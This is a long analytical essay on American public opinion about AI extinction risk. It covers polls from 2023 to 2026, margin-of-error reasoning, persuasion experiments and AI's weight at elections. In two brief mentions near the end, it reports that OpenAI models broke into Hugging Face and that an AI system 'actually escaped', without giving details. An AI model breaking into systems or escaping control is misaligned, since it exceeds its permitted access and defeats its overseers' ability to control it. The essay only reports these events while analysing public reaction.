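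Rethink Priorities ran the June poll mainly to find out whether Americans agreed with the extinction statement. It recruited 2,503 adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and kept the 2,407 who consented, answered and passed its attention checks. Such volunteers are not typical Americans, so the analysts estimated how answers varied with characteristics such as age, income, education, party and state. They then weighted the estimate for each combination of characteristics by its share of the population.

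The survey showed respondents the statement and asked about agreement and support separately. An estimated 59% of Americans agreed with the statement, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. An estimated 58% supported it and 22% opposed it.

These figures do not show that the warning changed anyone's mind. The statement names no cost for making the risk of extinction a "global priority", and many people would have agreed to it in 2022 if asked. Rethink Priorities had no results for the same question from before 30 May. Its respondents also read the statement during the survey, so the result is weak evidence about the many Americans who never saw it. To measure persuasion, a pollster would need to show the statement to some people and not to others, as in the experiments described in the next section.

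The same poll shows how much answers depend on the form of the question. In April, with a scale of verbal answers, an estimated 66% of Americans thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". In June, Rethink Priorities asked instead for a percentage chance of extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26%, the median was 15%, and the most common answer was about 1%. The difference probably arose because people who would tick "not at all likely" will also write down 5% or 10% when asked for a number, not because the public panicked in the seven weeks between the two surveys.

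### The 2024 OpenAI departures

No pollster seems to have asked Americans about losing control of AI in both April and June 2024, so a short-lived reaction to the resignations of Leike and Sutskever could have gone undetected. The available poll series have longer gaps between surveys, and none of them shows a rise.

YouGov's figure for concern about extinction fell from 43% to 36% between November 2023 and the end of 2024. Pew's went from 52% to 51%. The polls closest to the event were about jobs. YouGov found that 35% of American workers worried in March 2024 that AI would take their job or reduce their hours, and 34% did in August. Leike's complaint was about safety at OpenAI, so it was unlikely to affect answers about jobs, but widespread alarm might have.

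In its annual survey with Bentley University, Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes toward AI improved for two years, including the spring of 2024, then worsened in 2026. People were getting used to the technology, and many had begun to find it useful. All of these surveys together could not rule out an effect of one or two points hidden by that trend, but they do rule out the idea that the departures turned the public against AI.

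Opinion of AI worsened well before Coxon resigned. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reported that the share of adults who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40% in the Bentley-Gallup survey of May 2026. Among those aged 18 to 29, it was nearly half. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), which asked a similar question about people's day-to-day lives, found that the share expecting more harm than good rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. A fall in the share of people with no opinion matches about two-thirds of that increase.

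Sharma resigned in February 2026, six weeks before Quinnipiac's March poll, but his letter had only about a million views worldwide and could hardly have moved national opinion by 11 points. The share of Quinnipiac's respondents who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose even more over the same eleven months, from 56% to 70%. Opinion also turned against data centres in February and March.

### September 2026

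Coxon's posts reached far more people than any earlier warning did on X, so if warnings can change national opinion within days, the change should be visible in September 2026. The best-timed evidence is a poll in which Reuters and Ipsos ask whether AI is having a positive or negative effect on society. In interviews over the four days to 20 September, 39% said negative, up from 36% in August, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). That was the highest figure since they began asking the question in March.

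Whether three points is a real change depends on the size of both samples. September's was 1,277. Reuters does not give August's, so suppose first that it was the same:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.36\times 0.64}{1277}+\frac{0.39\times 0.61}{1277}}\approx 0.038$$

The margin of error on the change is 3.8 points, larger than the change itself, so the rise could be due to chance. August's exact sample size makes little difference to this conclusion. Reuters and Ipsos would have had to interview about 4,800 people that month to bring the margin below three points. If weighting increases the variance by half, no August sample would be large enough, because September's sample alone contributes a margin of 3.3 points.

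The true rise could also be larger than the measured one. Assuming equal samples, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about one point to a rise of nearly seven, or nearly eight after allowing for weighting. That upper limit rules out a ten-point swing in two weeks, the kind of shift many people assumed had happened when they saw the view counts.

The record high in the headline is weaker evidence of a rise than it seems. If Reuters and Ipsos asked every month, September was the seventh reading, and the latest of seven readings will be the highest one time in seven even if opinion never changes. The figure may have drifted slowly upwards. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* asked what appears to be the same question earlier in 2026, and reported that 35% called AI's effect negative and most people called it mixed.

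Lack of awareness did not limit the rise. In the September poll, 69% said they had followed the news about major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. That subject is broader than Coxon, but the figure shows roughly how many people the month's news reached. If those people accounted for all of a seven-point rise, about one in ten of them changed their answer, or about one in 23 if the true rise was three points.

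A person could believe everything Coxon wrote without changing their answer, because the question is about AI's effect now and his claim was about what it might do by the end of the decade. Someone who happily uses a chatbot at work but fears the next generation of models could reasonably call today's effect mixed.

Quinnipiac asked about the future, though only about people's daily lives. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), compared with 55% in March. If September's sample was about the size of March's (1,397), the margin of error on that change is 3.7 points. The data therefore allow a rise since March of at most two points, or at most two to three with the allowance for weighting. Because the baseline is six months old, this comparison could miss a dip in worry over the summer followed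 by a recovery in September, but the Reuters/Ipsos readings show no sign of a summer dip.

Other pollsters reported rising concern more emphatically. *The Economist*'s weekly poll with YouGov interviewed Americans from 18 to 21 September, and YouGov headlined the results *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In Britain, YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after what it called a series of warnings that week. Neither headline gives a date for the increase, which could have begun the previous winter, before the warnings. In December 2025, before Coxon, 75% of Britons told YouGov they were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity.

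A publication date can mislead in the same way. Pew interviewed people in June 2026 and found Democrats more worried about AI than Republicans. It released the figures on 16 September, so a reader could easily have mistaken them for a response to the previous week's news.

### Liberals and conservatives

Concern about extinction has risen by 19 points among liberals since 2023 and fallen by one point among conservatives, according to YouGov. In 2023 conservatives were, if anything, slightly more worried than liberals. The subgroups are small, but if each poll included about 300 liberals, the margin of error on their change would be eight points, so a 19-point rise is not noise.

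A gap between Democrats and Republicans had opened by early 2026. Between 18 February and 1 March, YouGov asked 2,177 Americans whether they were concerned that "a technology", not specifically AI, would cause the end of the human race. *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were. In Pew's June survey, according to Roser, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. The differences look larger after Coxon's resignation. In the Economist/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

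These polls used different questions, so they don't establish that the September warnings widened the gap. The "very serious" answer covers only the most worried people, and a political divide is often widest among them. A fair test would need the same question asked in both August and late September, with results broken down by party.

A warning might also persuade only one party's supporters. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) notes that President Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax". Senator Sanders had endorsed Coxon's warning the day after Coxon resigned. Voters who know little about a subject often adopt the views of politicians they trust, so the same warning could frighten Democrats and reassure Republicans, who would dismiss it as partisan. If so, a national average would understate how many people reacted. But the partisan gap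 of early 2026 cannot have come from the events of September, and a simpler explanation for much of it is that Democrats came to associate AI with an administration and a group of technology executives they disliked.

Conservatives are about as worried about extinction from AI as they were in 2023, despite three and a half years of resignations and open letters, some of them from people with no obvious political motive. This is hard to explain if a warning that requires sacrifice persuades because the sacrifice proves the speaker's sincerity, since sincerity should impress people of any party.

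### October and November

In November, Roser highlighted a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of Americans said they were concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Compared with YouGov's 43% from June 2025, that appears to show a sharp rise in fear.

Much of the difference probably comes from the wording. YouGov asks about AI causing the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asks about systems that could *potentially* threaten survival, which is much easier to worry about. Pollsters who ask for a firmer judgement get much lower figures. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters called extinction from AI likely in a poll that ended on 3 June, three months before Coxon resigned. In mid-October, 33% of 2,545 adults in a poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos saw a high risk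 of it. These two figures are closer in meaning, but the six-point gap cannot count as a rise because "likely" and "high risk" are different questions, and one poll sampled registered voters while the other sampled all adults.

Coxon's warning was mainly about losing control of the technology, but in the same Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. A respondent who answered "very concerned" about human survival may have been thinking of terrorists or a hostile government.

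In ABC's October poll, 57% also called AI bad for society, 18 points more than had called its effect negative in the Reuters/Ipsos poll three weeks earlier. Again, the format explains most of the gap. Almost all of ABC's respondents chose either good or bad, while half of those in the Reuters/Ipsos poll chose neither. Roser shows that many people take a middle answer when a pollster offers one, as 37% did in Pew's latest survey.

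On 8 October, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% held that view in another poll, by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The poll shows that Americans were uneasy a month after the resignation, but not how uneasy they had been a month before it. Roser's five surveys have the same limitation. Four date from between March and July, and the fifth is the ABC poll.

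It is therefore unclear whether any rise in September lasted into October or November. To find out, a pollster would have to ask the same question in August, late September and November, and no known published series includes all three. A pollster who interviewed the same people each time could use a fairly small sample. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania has such a panel. Of the 1,320 adults it interviewed about AI between 16 June and 19 July 2026, 1,241 had also taken part in February or March, according to its *AI W38 Topline* (2026).

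Re-interviewing people removes the luck of drawing two different samples. If a share $u$ of $n$ people switch to a more worried answer and a share $d$ switch away from it, the margin of error of the net change is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{u+d-(u-d)^2}{n}}$$

If 10% of the 1,241 respondents became worried and 7% stopped worrying, many of them for no particular reason, the net rise would be three points, with a margin of error of 2.3 points before weighting. Reuters and Ipsos, using two separate samples of about the same size, had a margin of 3.8 points on the same rise. Annenberg's summer interviews would be a good baseline for another round because they ended nine days before the July letter and seven weeks before Coxon resigned.

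## What experiments show about hearing a warning

An experiment can separate the effect of a warning from the effects of other news that month, which even a well-timed poll cannot do. Researchers recruit a few thousand people, randomly assign some of them to read the warning, and then ask everyone the same questions.

### Why random assignment removes rival causes

Any comparison between people who met a warning and people who did not mixes two things:

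$$\text{difference in answers}=\text{effect of the warning}+\text{difference that existed anyway}$$

Comparing polls from August and late September 2026 would mix the effect of hearing the warning with the effects of everything else that changed opinion in those weeks. Comparing people who had heard of Coxon with people polled the same day who had not would be no better, because people who follow AI news differ from everyone else to begin with.

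Random assignment makes the second term zero on average, because both groups have lived through the same news and chance spreads anxious people, retired people and Democrats roughly evenly between them. Some chance differences remain, but they shrink as the groups grow, and the margin-of-error formula for comparing two polls gives their likely size.

The drawback is that participants finish the text because they are paid to, when at home they might have scrolled past it. An experiment therefore measures how a warning affects people who read it, but the warning's effect on the country also depends on how many people read it.

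### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the largest test, published as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They tested the common complaint that talk of extinction draws the public's attention away from harms AI already causes, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Their three experiments, run in 2024, had 10,800 volunteers from Prolific, the paid-research website that Rethink Priorities also used.

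One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely it was to happen within ten years and how large the impact would be.

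The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines, compared with reading nothing. A dash means that the article gives no estimate.

| Belief | February 2024, 3,000 Americans | May 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | June 2024, 4,800 Americans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | — | +0.25 |
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 10) | — | — | +0.31* |
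| AI can cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | — | +0.12* |
| Present harms are likely (1 to 10) | — | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Present harms would have a large impact (1 to 10) | — | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The asterisks mark results that fail the usual 5% significance test once Hoes and Gilardi correct for the number of tests they ran. The correction matters because they registered 69 hypotheses in advance.

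The headlines made extinction seem modestly more possible. A rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale is equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up one step while the rest did not move. On the ten-point scale, the effect was about half as large relative to the length of the scale, and it could be due to chance.

The headlines did not reliably reduce concern about present harms. The only sign that they distracted people from those harms was the drop of 0.42 in May, which fell just short of statistical significance after correction and did not recur in the larger June experiment. In every group, participants rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

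*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, accepts this result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A regulator has to divide its budget between problems, whereas a person can more easily worry about two at once.

"Concern" also overstates what changed. The capability question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, and Hoes and Gilardi suspected after the first experiment that it mixed up likelihood and impact. Someone could believe that AI is capable of ending humanity without worrying about it. The article reports no later interviews, so it is unclear how long the effect lasted.

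### Articles and videos, before and after

In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns for public awareness of extinction risks, tested real news items on 350 Americans recruited through Prolific. Each item went to 50 participants, who answered the same questions before and after seeing it. They listed the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next hundred years, estimated the chance that AI would be the cause, and rated their concern from 0 to 10.

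| News item | Named AI for the first time or ranked it higher | Rise in average estimated chance | Rise in average concern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The Economist*, on stopping AI "going rogue" | 52% | About 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN, interview with the computer scientist Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC, interview with the psychologist Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to shut AI down | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
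| *Time*, Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy on uncontrollable AI | — | About 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News, article on Geoffrey Hinton's fears | About 30% | About 4 points | 0.9 |
| Fox News, video of the White House's response | About 30% | About 8 points | 0.7 |

There was no control group. This matters because participants answer the same question twice within minutes and can guess what the researcher hopes to see. Outside news is not a concern, since little happens in the world during a short video. The first column is affected most, because anyone asked to list causes of extinction straight after reading about AI and extinction will probably write "AI" while it is on their mind. That answer is weak evidence of what they would write a week later.

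Concern rose by 7% to 15% of the scale's length, compared with 3% to 7% for the capability ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. Full articles and videos may persuade better than headlines, but part of the gap probably comes from people giving the answer they think is expected.

The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade more. Over 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC and *Time*, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox groups. But with 50 people per item, the margin of error on a difference is about 19 points, so the 22-point gap between *The Economist* and Fox only just exceeds it. The items also differed in speaker, length and argument. To isolate the effect of trust, the Observatory would have had to show the same article under two different logos.

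### How much a passing mention matters

Most people who encounter a warning catch only a sentence about it, rather than reading five headlines or watching an interview. YouGov tested something close to this by accident in April 2023, after critics complained that two earlier questions in its first poll on AI and extinction had frightened people into their answer about extinction. One question was about AI overtaking human intelligence. The other was about the pause letter and quoted its phrase "profound risks to society and humanity".

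YouGov therefore ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April. It dropped the question on intelligence, moved the question about a pause to after the extinction questions, and listed AI beside eight other possible causes of extinction, including nuclear weapons and asteroids. It also let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10% did. In both polls, 46% were very or somewhat concerned.

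A brief mention of a warning therefore seems to do little to a person's concern. The margin of error on the comparison is 3.2 points, or 3.9 if weighting increases the variance by half, so an effect of two or three points could have gone undetected. YouGov also changed several things at once, and their effects could have cancelled out. The pause letter had been in the news for over a week, so many respondents in both polls already knew about it, and the comparison is better evidence about the effect of one more mention than about the effect of the first. It does make it less likely that question order caused the fall to 43% that YouGov recorded that November.

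The second poll also included an experiment. YouGov randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about a six-month pause in some AI development. With no mention of the letter, 57% supported a pause. Support was 61% when the question cited the letter and its fears, and 60% when it added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks. Each group had about 333 people, which gives a margin of error of 7.5 points, so neither the warning nor the rebuttal had a detectable effect. The identical question about the letter had drawn 69% support in the first poll, so differences in timing, sample or surrounding questions mattered more than whether the question mentioned the warning.

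An experiment from before ChatGPT had similar results. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* compared a hopeful sentence about social progress with a "Pandora's box" sentence, which warned that AI could end humanity. Support for developing AI was 59% among people who read the hopeful sentence, 55% among those who read the warning, and 58% among those who read neither. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference.

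Longer texts may do more to increase support for regulation. In a pilot study by Wilson, 56% of participants became moderately or much more supportive of federal AI rules after reading a three-minute article on superintelligence, and 52% became more concerned about catastrophe. These figures cover only people who read the article, so they share the weakness of the Observatory's tests.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between hypothetical packages of AI rules. Respondents who saw AI as a high risk preferred safety-focused rules over innovation-focused ones by a wider margin than respondents who saw it as a low risk. Unlike the packages, respondents' views of the risk could not be assigned, so this difference may not be an effect of fear. People who already like regulation may be more likely to call AI dangerous, in which case frightening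 someone would not make them support safety rules.

### The Harvard audience

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what an audience thought before and after an hour-long event, a much longer exposure to a warning than a passing mention. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who put counterarguments to him. Audience questions followed.

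About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median probability | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Average probability | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agree that the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |
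| Average confidence in own estimate (1 to 5) | 2.72 | 3.02 |

The average rose 6.4 points, which is a fairer summary of the change than the large jump in the median. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one, and six chose a lower one. Those changes were enough to move the median into a higher range.

The attendees had chosen to spend an evening at a talk with "everyone dies" in its title. Their median estimate beforehand was about 50%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 had a median of 5%. People this far from typical may have been unusually open to the argument, or may have had less room to raise their estimates. Either way, the result can't be generalized to the public.

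Without a control group, it is also unclear how much of the rise came from the arguments. People who have just applauded a speaker may shift their answers towards the speaker's view, even in an anonymous survey. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If they left early because they were unimpressed, the answers of the 89 who remained would overstate the effect. A fairer design would have offered places by lottery and also surveyed the people who missed out, on the same evening.

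The most useful result is that people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates more than those who knew it well. Among the 15 who had heard only a little, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and the average rise was 12 points. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, the average rise was three points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. If that pattern holds outside Harvard, each new warning has fewer newcomers to persuade, which would help explain why the polls barely moved in September 2026 despite the enormous audience for Coxon's posts. However, Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when people shaken by the talk might have felt that they had known very little before.

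### Extinction or everyday harms

Some campaigners have concluded that warning people about extinction is a mistake even if the warning is true. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that three years of prominent extinction warnings produced no mass movement. It attributes this to three habits of mind: people push away reminders of death, find fast AI progress unrealistic because they underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers that resemble nothing in their own lives. It therefore recommends that campaigns start with jobs, children and relationships, then steer the resulting pressure towards safety testing, audits and liability rules that would also guard against catastrophe.

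A survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four randomly drawn messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children's safety also did well. Messages about extinction came last overall and last or second-last in most demographic groups.

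This method ranks messages well, but it cannot show that any of them works. Each question produces one winner and one loser, so some theme must finish last even if all six would move people to protest. The survey also did not require respondents to act on a message, even by signing something. In the same team's focus groups, people worried about their jobs rarely connected the worry with politics and tended to think that retraining was up to them. The survey tested only three messages per theme, a small sample of what a campaigner might say, so one odd message about AI as a therapist pulled down the mental-health average.

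The gaps narrow when people rate each worry separately. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports a survey of 403 Americans, also from October 2025, in which misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest of 16 concerns. Job losses came fourth and handing more and more control to AI came seventh, within a group of 12 concerns with similar scores. Gradually losing control to AI differs from extinction, but it is hardly an everyday harm.

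Trippenbach and colleagues also use Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked with the extinction statement in May 2023 but stayed low, and searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press covered a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. This suggests that the warnings drew little public interest, but curious readers in 2023 could have searched for Hinton's name or the pause letter instead.

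The psychological part of the argument is the weakest, and the paper concedes that nobody had tested it directly for AI. Hoes and Gilardi's readers came away thinking extinction more plausible, which is not what we would expect if reminders of death made most people dismiss the message.

All four people who wrote the paper work in or near advocacy. Trippenbach and Scala are at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to get the public to act on AI risk, and the others are at the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They accept that AI could cause extinction, so they had no motive to play down the danger, but they did have a stake in the strategy they recommend.

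The events of 2026 partly supported that argument. Anger about data centres, a concrete local grievance, stopped or delayed dozens of projects, which no extinction warning had done. Coxon's warning reached a vast audience, but the Reuters/Ipsos poll afterwards showed a change too small to distinguish from chance. However, his posts were about as stark as a message can be, and people still shared them.

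The idea that AI could cause extinction has also become more familiar. When the Existential Risk Observatory asked Americans to list likely causes of extinction, before showing them anything, about 7% named AI in December 2022 and 12% in April 2023. In a later survey of 300 Prolific volunteers, 24% did, according to the Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The share more than tripled, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply ignored the warnings, though ChatGPT surely contributed to the rise and the surveys measured awareness, not action.

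The two approaches may also work better together. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who registered their reactions on dials as they listened. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), one storyline worked with all the groups. It began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face, and finally reached catastrophe. Focus groups are small and these had no control group, but the order makes sense because, after July, campaigners could cite a precedent in which an AI system had actually escaped.

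### What nobody has varied

All of these studies exposed people to a warning once and measured the effect almost immediately. Coxon's audience encountered his claim repeatedly over several days, which is how an availability cascade builds belief. Repetition might strengthen the small effects found in the experiments, or people might tire of the message. To find out, a study would need to expose people to a warning several times over weeks and interview them a final time long after the last exposure.

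Real warnings also meet opposition. President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" within a week of Coxon's resignation. The only rebuttal in these experiments was YouGov's single sentence about critics of the pause letter. That sentence had no measurable effect, but it cited unnamed critics, so it is weak evidence of how respondents would react to a rebuttal from a president many of them voted for.

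None of the experiments isolates the effect of a speaker giving something up to make a warning. The Observatory happened to have a chance to study this. It tested the Fox article about Hinton's fears in April 2023, while he still worked at Google, and he left within weeks. Showing the same article to new participants in May, with a line about his departure added for half of them, would have measured how much leaving added to the effect of his warning.

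The experiment is still cheap to run. Everyone would read the same warning from the same researcher, but participants would be randomly assigned to read either that the researcher had kept the job or that the researcher had resigned and forfeited shares. Half of each group would also read a rebuttal from the company. With about 740 people in each of the four resulting groups, or roughly 3,000 in total, the margin of error on the difference between any two groups would be five percentage points. Hoes and Gilardi recruited about that many participants for their first experiment alone.

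## Support for slowing AI and its weight at elections

In 2026 polls, most Americans said AI should be developed more slowly, but hardly any named it as the issue that mattered most to their vote. Candidates who campaigned on AI in that November's midterms talked mostly about data centres, electricity bills and the industry's political influence, and seldom about extinction.

### Support for a pause in spring 2023

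More Americans supported the pause letter's proposal than worried about AI. In YouGov's April 2023 experiment, about 60% supported a six-month pause under each of the three wordings, and about a fifth opposed it. Later that month, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 adults a similar question and estimated that 51% would support a pause and 25% would oppose one. In the same poll, 72% worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives, so at least 23% of adults must have supported a pause without worrying much. This is understandable, since a pause sounds prudent and would have required no sacrifice from most of them.

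Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, attribute the lower support in their poll than in YouGov's to their more neutral wording. In one version of its poll, YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Elsey and Moss told respondents that "some" had and that other technology leaders disagreed. But YouGov's own experiment found that mentioning critics made no detectable difference, so differences between the two samples are at least as likely to explain the gap.

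Support for regulating AI was high before anyone signed the letter. Elsey and Moss cite a Harris-MITRE poll from November 2022 in which 82% of adults supported government regulation. In January 2023, Monmouth University found 55% in favour of a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 41% against. Elsey and Moss asked nearly the same question in April and found 70% in favour and 21% against.

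That 15-point rise cannot safely be credited to the letter. Only 9% of Monmouth's respondents expected AI to do more good than harm, compared with 48% in the April poll. The letter could hardly have made people so much more optimistic about AI, so the polls themselves must differ in some way that makes them unsafe to compare.

### September and October 2026

Four polls asked about the pace of AI in the month after Coxon resigned.

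| Poll | Date and sample | For slowing or stopping | Against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politico/Public First | 13 to 15 September, 2,064 adults | 48% would pause | 31% would continue |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September, 1,277 adults | 55% call slowing good | 13% call it bad |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | 30% would stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% would slow down | At most 23% |
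| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | 64% say AI is developing too fast | 27% say the pace is about right, 8% too slow |

The lead for slowing or stopping was 17 points in the Politico poll and at least 54 in Quinnipiac's. Opinion could not have moved that far in two weeks, so most of the gap must come from differences in the questions. According to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), Politico's pollster gave a reason for each side. Respondents could say that AI was already "good enough" and developers should pause to reduce the risks, or that development should continue because advanced AI could bring large benefits. The article mentions no milder option between the two.

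The Quinnipiac University Poll gave people four options, and many of those who wanted change chose slowing AI development over stopping it. Only 30% wanted to stop it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also concluded, from its own September poll, that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Some of the 48% who backed a pause in the Politico poll would probably have chosen a slowdown if the question had offered one.

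Most of AP-NORC's respondents thought AI was developing too fast, which is not quite the same as wanting someone to slow it. A respondent might think this and still distrust any government that tried.

Quinnipiac asked about a specific policy and found 86% in favour of requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 9% against. The question presents slower development as a drawback, but most respondents wanted it anyway. Support might be lower if the question mentioned delayed medical treatments or less valuable pensions.

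Democrats were more likely than Republicans to support a pause. In the Politico poll, 58% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 supported one. So did 44% of Trump voters, even though the president was arguing against slowing down at the time. Elsey and Moss had found no such difference between the parties in April 2023.

### Competition with China

Trump argued that a slowdown would give China an advantage. Most Americans still choose caution when a poll asks them to weigh safety against competition. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* reports that 73% of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% chose keeping a lead over other countries. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, describes a similar result from a December 2025 Fox News poll of registered voters.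 About 80% preferred a careful approach, and about 20% preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

Caution is an easy choice in both questions. Few people will speak against developing something "safely and responsibly", and respondents can choose that answer while assuming America would stay ahead regardless. Neither question describes what would happen if Chinese companies continued at full speed.

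AP-NORC asked people to rate separately how important it is for the government to keep AI under human control and to compete with China. The Associated Press reports that about 80% called human control extremely or very important, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Since those shares add up to well over 100%, at least about a quarter of adults must have rated both goals highly. They are the people most likely to change their minds about a slowdown if they thought China would ignore it. A pollster could measure how many would by asking everyone the same question about slowing AI but mentioning China to only a random half. It is unclear whether anyone has done this.

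### Which comparisons over time are valid

Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast before Coxon resigned. In early February, Bevan's *To AI or Not To AI?* (2026) reported a Fox News poll in which 60% of voters said the use of AI was moving too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63% later that month. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported 71% in a May Economist/YouGov poll.

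These figures aren't one series, because the wording and the answer options changed each time. Treating them as one that ends with AP-NORC's 64% in October would imply that concern about the pace of AI fell over a summer of break-ins and warnings. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did, while nearly all of AP-NORC's respondents picked one of the three speeds. Among Pew's respondents who picked a speed, 75% said "too quickly". The change between February and October is therefore a rise of one point if Pew's unsure respondents are included, or a fall of 11 if they are excluded.

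Support for a pause is also hard to compare over time because the survey questions differed. In April 2023, between 51% and 61% supported a six-month halt to some AI development. In September 2026, 48% supported a pause with no time limit. A person could consistently support the first and oppose the second, so the lower figure may not mean that support fell.

No pollster seems to have asked about slowing AI in the same words shortly before and shortly after 8 September 2026, so the effect of Coxon's resignation on support for a slowdown is unknown. In February, a majority already thought AI was moving too fast, so the resignation did not create that majority.

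### AI as a political priority

Pollsters measured the political priority of AI in several ways during 2026, with wildly different results.

| Poll | What it asked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Argument, 29 May to 3 June | Top two issues | 6% included AI |
| *New York Times*/Siena, October | Most important issue for deciding one's vote, in one's own words | Under 0.5% named AI or data centres |
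| NBC exit poll, November | How large a factor AI and data centres were | 56% said crucial or major |

In the first poll, described by Jain, 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI was likely. A quarter of all voters thought so but did not put AI in their top two issues, which leaves about 2% who expected extinction and ranked AI that high. So roughly 7% of the people who expected extinction made AI a top issue, compared with roughly 5% of everyone else. Given the rounding in the published figures, the two rates could be equal. Expecting extinction seems to have made almost no difference to whether voters treated AI as a priority.

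Jain thinks this is because the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. He compares AI to abortion, where polls gave little sign of how badly Republicans would suffer until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. On that view, an AI disaster could quickly make AI a priority, but it would have to be worse than the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened three months before the *Times*/Siena poll.

 

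Another possibility is that many of the 27% did not hold the belief very firmly. Respondents can call extinction "likely" in a survey without having to act on it. Voters may also doubt that their vote would help. In the Fox News poll that Bevan describes, 63% lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, and AP-NORC found that few people thought either party was better at handling it. An issue can't move many votes from one party to the other if voters see no difference between them. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also found little partisan division over AI, and its researcher Matt Levendusky thought a party could gain an advantage by persuading the public that it had the right approach.

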